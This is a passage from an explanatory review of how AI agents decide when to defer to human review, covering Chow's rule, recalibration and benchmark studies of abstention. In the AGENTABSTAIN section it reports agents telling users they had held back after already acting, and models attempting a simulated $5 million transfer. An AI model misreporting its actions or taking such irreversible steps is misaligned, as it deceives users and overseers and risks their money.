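| 10% | 33.7% | 0.6% | 0.673 |

Gupta chose the 40% threshold because it had the lowest cost on a separate calibration set. On the test tickets, it cut the cost by 38% compared with routing everything. Chow's rule would give a 20% threshold if the probabilities were right, but that threshold cut the cost by only 27%.

The classifier was underconfident. Of the tickets with a stated error probability between 30% and 40%, only about 16% were wrong, so routing them was worthwhile. Between 40% and 50%, about 27% were wrong. The cheapest threshold was therefore close to the point where the true error probability passed 20%, consistent with Chow's rule. The best stated thresholds for the four trained classifiers ranged from 10% to 40%, even though the costs were the same. Each classifier saved between 35% and 38%.

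Gupta also tested four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with two prompts each. The best was right on 47.7% of tickets, compared with 87.9% for the best trained classifier on the same tickets. The comparison is weak evidence of what newer models could do, because these models were small and were given only the queue names and at most 24 examples. The tested models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 33 to 59 percentage points.

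Recalibration cut that gap to between 1 and 5 points but barely changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. With one prompt, GPT-4o-mini reported full confidence on every ticket and was right on 46%. Recalibration changed its confidence to 48% on every ticket, which is close to its actual accuracy but doesn't help in choosing which tickets to route. In seven of the eight setups, Chow's rule with recalibrated probabilities deferred every ticket. In the eighth, it routed 19 of 1,000, all correctly.

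### Correcting the probabilities

A company that has labelled past cases can use them to correct the probabilities in Chow's rule. It replaces each stated probability with the error rate observed among past payments given that probability, then applies the usual threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other rule that uses only the model's score has a lower expected cost, if the observed rates are accurate.

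The company could instead keep the original scores and pick the threshold with the lowest measured cost, as Gupta did. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) uses a similar method for yes-or-no decisions. It sets two cut-offs based on the classifier's measured performance and defers the cases between them, so it doesn't need exact probabilities.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating if the true risk never falls as the stated risk rises. The table compares the methods with and without this condition, giving total costs in reviews. It assumes that the company has measured the error rates accurately and that it treats payments with the same stated probability alike.

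| Fault in the agent's probabilities | Chow's rule, uncorrected | 2% limit on payments made | Threshold with lowest measured cost | Chow's rule, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understates every risk fourfold | 480 | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Understates only foreign payments fourfold | 430 | 430 | 420 | 380 |
| Swaps bands B and C | 560 | 560 | 460 | 380 |
| Gives bands B and C the same probability, 5.3% | 460 | 460 | 460 | 460 |

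Recalibration does best in the second and third rows because it can reverse the order of two groups of payments. Many standard methods, including the one Gupta used, never reverse the order, so they would do no better here than moving the threshold.

In the last row, nothing that uses only the score can help. The stated 5.3% is correct on average, but it covers 200 payments with a 3% chance of error and 100 with a 10% chance. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give an upper limit on the cost of such mixing, per payment in the group:

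½ × L × (√(V + (q − t)²) − |q − t|),

where L is the error cost, q the group's average error probability, t the threshold and V the variance of the true probabilities within the group. Here the formula gives about 0.3 reviews per payment, or 90 for the whole group, and the actual loss is 80. To recover it, the company needs a model that uses more information about each payment.

The researchers tested these ideas with six language models on 14 collections of text that might contain hate speech. Their estimate of the cost of miscalibration predicted the benefit of recalibrating very well, whereas standard measures of calibration error predicted it poorly. Those measures count every wrong probability, including those that do no harm because they leave the case on the correct side of the threshold. For the agent that understates every risk fourfold, only the error in band C matters.

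### Who decides what counts as an error

Recalibrating, minimizing measured cost and calibrating to an error rate all depend on correctly labelled past cases. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much labelling errors matter for systems that turn a question into a database query. Each system wrote 50 queries per question, grouped those that returned the same result, and answered only if the largest group reached a minimum size. The researchers set that minimum using conformal risk control, aiming for wrong answers on at most 10% of all questions.

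Researchers usually label an answer correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance, so a stricter test requires matching results on dozens of databases. Liu and colleagues also had two database experts judge the answers of two systems without seeing the results of either test. The table shows the share of all questions answered wrongly under each set of labels, with the cut-off still calibrated using the single-database labels.

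| Source of the labels | XiYanSQL | Kwai-AutoSQL |
|---|---|---|
| One database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The experts judged that both systems gave wrong answers at nearly twice the promised rate. The stricter test understated the risk for one system and overstated it for the other, partly because some reference queries were wrong. One query searched for a student's name in lower case, but the database stored it with capitals, so the query found nothing. As a result, a system that returned the right phone number failed the test. The experts reviewed only one run each of two of the four systems, but 97.9% of the time they agreed with each other on whether an answer was right.

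The systems' confidence also depended on which databases they used to group their queries. In all 16 combinations of score and system, the score based on these groups looked better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the labels came from the same databases. A company could make the same mistake by basing its agent's confidence on matching invoice numbers and then using the same match to label past payments as correct.

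Both approaches work less well when reviewers miss errors. If our company's reviewers missed half the errors in every band, a 2% target would in effect become a 4% target, and Chow's rule with recalibrated probabilities would act as if an error cost 10 reviews instead of 20. The change to the target does more damage here, because a 4% target lets the agent make every payment in band D and some in band E, while at an error cost of 10, acting on band C only breaks even. Chow's rule with the agent's original probabilities avoids this problem because it needs no labelled cases to set the threshold, but the company then has to trust those probabilities.

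### Does only an error rate come with a guarantee?

The guarantee for an error-rate target comes from counting errors on labelled cases. A company that states its costs can count those errors too, which answers the objection from supporters of error-rate targets that recalibration offers no proven limit.

Suppose the company decides in advance to let the agent act on bands A and B. The 95% upper confidence limit on their combined error rate is 1.96%, or 15.7 errors in 800 payments. Each error costs as much as 20 reviews, so these errors would cost as much as 314 reviews. Reviewing the 200 deferred payments brings the total to 514. If the share of payments in each band stays the same, the company can therefore be 95% confident that this policy costs at most about 51% as much as reviewing all 1,000 payments.

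If it recalibrates the bands using 1,000 past payments, it also has about a 94% chance of choosing the right policy for both B and C. It will wrongly defer band B only if at least 11 of the 200 payments in that band turn out wrong (a 4% chance), and it will wrongly act on band C only if at most 4 of the 100 in that band do (a 2% chance).

Conformal risk control can limit the cost of errors if that cost has a cap. With a target of 0.2 reviews per payment and a cap of 20 reviews, bands A and B pass because (180 + 20) / 1,001 is just under 0.2. This is equivalent to limiting errors to 1% of all payments if every error costs the same, but if costs vary, only the cost limit controls how much money is lost.

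The total cost, including deferrals, is harder to control this way because it first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens, so the original proof doesn't apply. Angelopoulos gives a version for any bounded loss, but it requires a setting with zero loss. Deferring every payment doesn't meet that requirement, because it eliminates the cost of errors but still incurs the cost of one review per payment.

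The bound is also loose for small samples. With six candidate policies and 1,000 cases, it allows an expected excess of about 6% of the largest possible loss. If that loss is 20 reviews, the excess could be 1.3 reviews per payment, which is more than the loss from reviewing every payment. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* proves that this way of choosing a threshold generally can't avoid some excess without further assumptions.

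The error-rate approach has two advantages over a guarantee on cost. Its guarantee needs no cost figure, and the agent can always meet the target by deferring every case, since it then makes no errors. A guarantee on cost gets weaker as the largest possible loss grows, and deferring every case may itself cost too much.

Without labelled cases, a company can use only Chow's rule, but it can still allow for miscalibration by making its threshold more cautious. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) assume that the designer knows only how far the probabilities might be from the truth, and choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. When errors cost much more than deferrals, this threshold can be lower than Chow's.

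For instance, suppose any stated probability under 5% could be wrong by up to 8 percentage points. A payment with a stated 4% chance of error might have a true chance of 12%, and making it would then cost 1.4 reviews more than deferring it. If the true chance were zero, deferring it would waste 1 review. The agent should defer because the possible loss from making the payment is larger. The two possible losses are equal at a stated probability of 2%, which becomes the new threshold. The agent that understates every risk fourfold would then defer band C again, and the total cost would return to 380 reviews.

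Labelled cases give a more precise correction, but both approaches can fail when new cases differ from the calibration set, as they did when Kotte moved models to new datasets.

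## Whether language models act on the costs they are told

So far, the company has applied the threshold in ordinary code. It could instead put the costs in the agent's instructions and leave the comparison to the model. One agent could then handle many tasks with different stakes. But this works only if models change their behaviour to match the costs they are given.

### Confidence targets

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

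Their remedy is for the test instructions to state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, which is 3 points for a target of 75%. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t.

This is Chow's rule with an error-probability threshold of 1 − t, except that the score counts everything relative to abstaining. In the running example, a wrong payment loses the company the cost of 19 reviews compared with deferring. A 95% confidence target sets a penalty of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 points, which matches the company's costs exactly.

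Kalai and colleagues say penalties would ideally reflect the harm that wrong answers do, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. A company that uses an agent for one job knows the application and can at least estimate the harm.

### Eight models and a stated cost

In the experiment that showed most models to be overconfident, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether models weigh costs. They used records of human decisions, such as whether guests kept their hotel bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

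The prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, for instance that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying this figure, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The table converts that accuracy into an error-probability threshold and an implied cost of an error.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Threshold | Implied price (deferrals) |
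|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 47% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 44% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 19% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 15% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 9% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 8% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None | None |

The prompts in these runs mentioned no costs, so the thresholds are the models' defaults. The last two models would escalate more than half the time even if the rule were always right. The threshold doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The figures are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to noisy results. If the models kept these defaults on our payments, GPT-5-nano would act on bands A and B at a total cost of 380 reviews, and GPT-5-mini would act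 on A to D at a cost of 720.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold for escalating a 25% chance of error. They counted how often each model's choice to act or escalate matched that threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
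| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless the model could also reason before deciding. Reasoning without a stated cost didn't help either, because the model predicted better but also escalated less. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice 13% of the time. The prompt gave it both numbers it needed, so it only had to multiply the error rate by four and check whether the result was above one.

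DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost no mistakes at cost ratios from 2 to 50, and none on the film data, which was not in its training data. When the prompt didn't give the accuracy, the model generated a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic with it. About 84% of its decisions were then right overall, but only 48% to 68% were right at a cost ratio of 4, where the generated figures were close to the threshold. If an error cost as much as 20 reviews, a model that assumed an accuracy of 75% to 85% would defer every payment, including those in band A.

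Training therefore taught the model a calculation that a line of code can do without error. The company still needs a way to estimate the chance that a payment is wrong.

### Telling a model the threshold

A designer can simplify the model's task by stating the threshold instead of the costs. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They told each model to answer only if it was more than T% confident and otherwise to ask a better-informed model for help, and they varied T from 0 to 100. They had already measured each model's confidence on the same questions from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, corrected using separate questions.

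All four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B) abstained more when their confidence was lower. The link is causal, at least in Gemma, whose abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5% when researchers strengthened or weakened its internal confidence signal.

But the models didn't apply the stated threshold accurately. On questions where GPT-4o had a 20% chance of being wrong, it should have answered whenever the required confidence was below 80%, yet it abstained on half of them when the required confidence was only about 46%. By the same fitted formula, GPT-4o would abstain more often than not at a required confidence of 95%, even on questions where it was certain. To make it answer half the time at a 5% error probability, the designer would have to set the required confidence to about 73%.

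GPT-4o also switched gradually from answering to abstaining. On the questions with a 20% chance of error, raising the stated figure from 15% to 77% would raise its abstention rate only from about 27% to 73%. A company that wants every band C payment reviewed can't rely on such a model to abstain on all of them.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at most settings. The researchers therefore generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one Gemma responded to most strongly. Three of the models had to reply with almost no text, so they had no room to reason. DeepSeek could write at length and came closest to giving its own confidence and the stated threshold equal weight. This fits the finding that stated costs work better with reasoning, although one model is weak evidence.

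### Very large penalties

Designers who fear a catastrophe may write an enormous penalty into the prompt. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM* by giving GPT-5 mini factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. In the prompt, they asked the model for its confidence and told it how many points a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" would score.

The table compares the model's behaviour with the threshold that would earn it the most points. The share of questions answered is calculated from other rates that the paper reports.

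| Points for right, wrong, "I don't know" | Threshold that earns the most points | Share answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 30% | 69% | 41.8% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 98.6% | 75% | 44.5% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 0.6% | 69% | 42.5% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 100, the model answered as often as before and was wrong as often, though it should have answered only when it was almost certain. Raising the reward for "I don't know" had much more effect, but the model still answered 43% of the questions when abstaining earned 40 points and answering could earn at most 1.

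A model that followed the stated costs would respond in the same way to a higher penalty for wrong answers and a higher reward for abstaining if both implied the same threshold. GPT-5 mini responded to only one of them. When Zong and colleagues kept the original points but added five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence, the model's share of wrong answers fell from 41.8% to 35.5%.

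This result comes from one small model on one set of questions, and other models may respond more strongly to large penalties. Until a company has tested its own model, it shouldn't rely on a stated penalty to protect it from a heavy-tailed loss.

### Whether agents notice the stakes themselves

Users seldom tell an agent what the cost of a mistake would be. They expect it to recognize that deleting a file calls for more care than describing one. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test when agents hold back. The tasks in each pair differ by one change that makes the second unsafe or impossible to do properly, such as a missing detail, two contradictory records or a broken tool. The agent should complete the first task and refuse or ask for clarification on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

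The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six open-weight models. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost as high and was the only model better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

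About half the pairs asked the agent to change something, for instance by sending an email or deleting a file. The rest asked only for a report or a check. The models correctly held back on 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second, and they used refusal language about equally often in both. An agent that weighed costs would have been more reluctant to make the changes. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. The instructions also gave no costs, so the test can't show how the models would have responded to stated costs.

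In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent told the user that it had held back, but in nearly all of these it had already taken the action. Three models tried to send a simulated $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. In tasks where the problem emerged partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

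These results support using controls that don't depend on the agent's judgement of the stakes, such as compulsory review of irreversible actions and limits on how much an agent can spend. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models aren't always better at holding back. Between generations, accuracy on tasks the model should decline rose by 13 points for Claude and 22 for Gemini, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

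### Training with rewards for abstaining

If stating costs in a prompt doesn't change a model's behavior, developers can build the costs into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to the same question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer can score "I don't know" between a wrong answer and a right one.

In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed score treats all errors alike and all abstentions alike. Under their method, a right answer earns about 1 point and a wrong one loses at least 1. The loss grows with the model's confidence, from 1.05 points at 30% to 1.41 at 90%. The reward for abstaining depends on how many of the model's other attempts at the question were right. Abstaining earns about 0.3 points if one of four was right and loses about 0.3 if three were.

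On three sets of questions and two models, this training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8%. The trained model then abstains on its own, with no adjustable threshold. The scores used in training imply a threshold near 50%, which treats an error as about as costly as two deferrals. A company that considers an error as costly as 20 deferrals would have to change the scores and retrain the model.

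Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to train the model Qwen3-14B to follow whatever confidence threshold τ the prompt states. They gave it short factual questions and scored a right answer 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. These are the scores that Kalai and colleagues propose, multiplied by 1 − τ.

Training made the model much more cautious but hardly taught it to use the confidence target stated in the prompt. When the target rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions the model answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a version trained with scores that ignored the target, so matching the scores to the target did not visibly make the model more responsive to it.

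One possible reason is that the training method uses only the differences between the scores of a model's responses to the same question. If every response is an answer, a higher target lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the stated cost has no effect on what the model learns. The model can learn from the cost only when some of its attempts at a question are abstentions.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, Qwen3-14B models trained with a penalty for errors scored 0.17 points more per question than those trained without one. This supports the view that ordinary scoring encourages guessing, but a model can learn to guess less without adjusting to a stated cost.

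### Applying the threshold outside the model

Terven and colleagues compared these methods with a threshold applied outside the model. Qwen3-14B generated an answer to every question, and a separate step estimated the chance that the answer was right and showed the answer only if that chance exceeded the target. One version of this step used the model's own recalibrated estimate. The other used a selector, a copy of the model trained to tell right answers from wrong ones.

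The table shows the average results for confidence targets of 65% and 85%. Always abstaining scores zero.

| Method | Share answered, first question set | Wrong among answers, first set | Score per 100 questions, first set | Score per 100 questions, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Trained, scores ignore the target | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 | −7.7 |
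| Trained, scores follow the target | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Outside, model's own estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| Outside, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | −1.2 |

Stating the target in the prompt did far worse than never answering. The selector did best on the first set, and it also responded to the target. When the target rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions answered fell from about 41% to 21%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 16.2% to 11.3%. The selector also trained faster, taking about 40 minutes on the researchers' machine, compared with about two hours for each reinforcement learning run. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the other trained models from 504.

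On the second set, no method beat always abstaining. The researchers had calibrated both outside filters on the first set, and 43% of the answers the selector let through on the second set were wrong. Code applies the threshold exactly, but it can't correct probabilities that are wrong for new cases.

The outside step can also use information inside the model that doesn't reach its answers. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. It found that the parts of a model that promote answering tend to act early, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small separate program that read the activity of these parts was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference, and it cut unnecessary abstentions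 from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar program to stop a model partway through its reasoning. The program estimates the chance that the final answer will be right and stops the model when that chance falls below the value of handing over the problem. If a right answer is worth 1 and handing over is worth 0.95, the program stops the model once its chance of error exceeds 5%. Phi-3 got 16% of a set of olympiad problems right when it answered them all. When the program stopped it on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% under the other methods.

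If the agent can hand over midway, the threshold should also reflect the cost of finishing the task. The rule in Shaikh (2026), *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, amounts to deferring when

p > e + (c − k) / L,

where k is the cost of the work the agent still has to do, and e, as before, is the reviewer's chance of error. Once the agent has finished, k is zero and this is the earlier rule for reviewers who make mistakes. If the remaining work would cost as much as 0.4 reviews, a reviewer who errs on 2% of payments gives a threshold of 5% instead of 7%. Shaikh proves that the excess cost of this policy depends on how well calibrated the estimated chance of success is.

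A company that rents a model from a developer usually can't read its internal activity, but it can prompt the model for a confidence estimate and apply the threshold to that. In the experiment by Zong and colleagues, this thresholding gave fewer wrong answers from GPT-5 mini than their full prompt when both methods answered 56% of the questions (32.3% against 35.5%). The full prompt was slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly better for Llama 3 8B (51.5% wrong against 57.1%), so a company can't assume either method is best for the model it rents.

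Applying the threshold outside the model has another weakness for agents. To know when to abstain, an agent often has to notice that two records disagree or that an instruction is ambiguous, and a model that misses the problem may report high confidence. The instructions should therefore still tell the agent what kinds of problem to look for, even if code compares its confidence with the threshold.

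People who prefer an error-rate target can still use a model that follows instructions inaccurately. They can run the agent on past cases with several different confidence figures in the prompt, then use Learn-then-Test to choose a figure that meets the target. It doesn't matter that GPT-4o treats 73% as if it meant 95%, as long as it makes few enough errors at that setting. The method does require a setting that affects the model's behavior, and the size of the penalty had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini.

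The company would have to repeat this test for each new model. Most of the experiments that stated costs and thresholds used small or older models, and the newest results here, for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, come from tasks that stated no costs. A newer model may follow stated costs and thresholds much better. The company can check by running the agent on the same past payments with several stated error costs and seeing whether it defers the bands that Chow's rule would.
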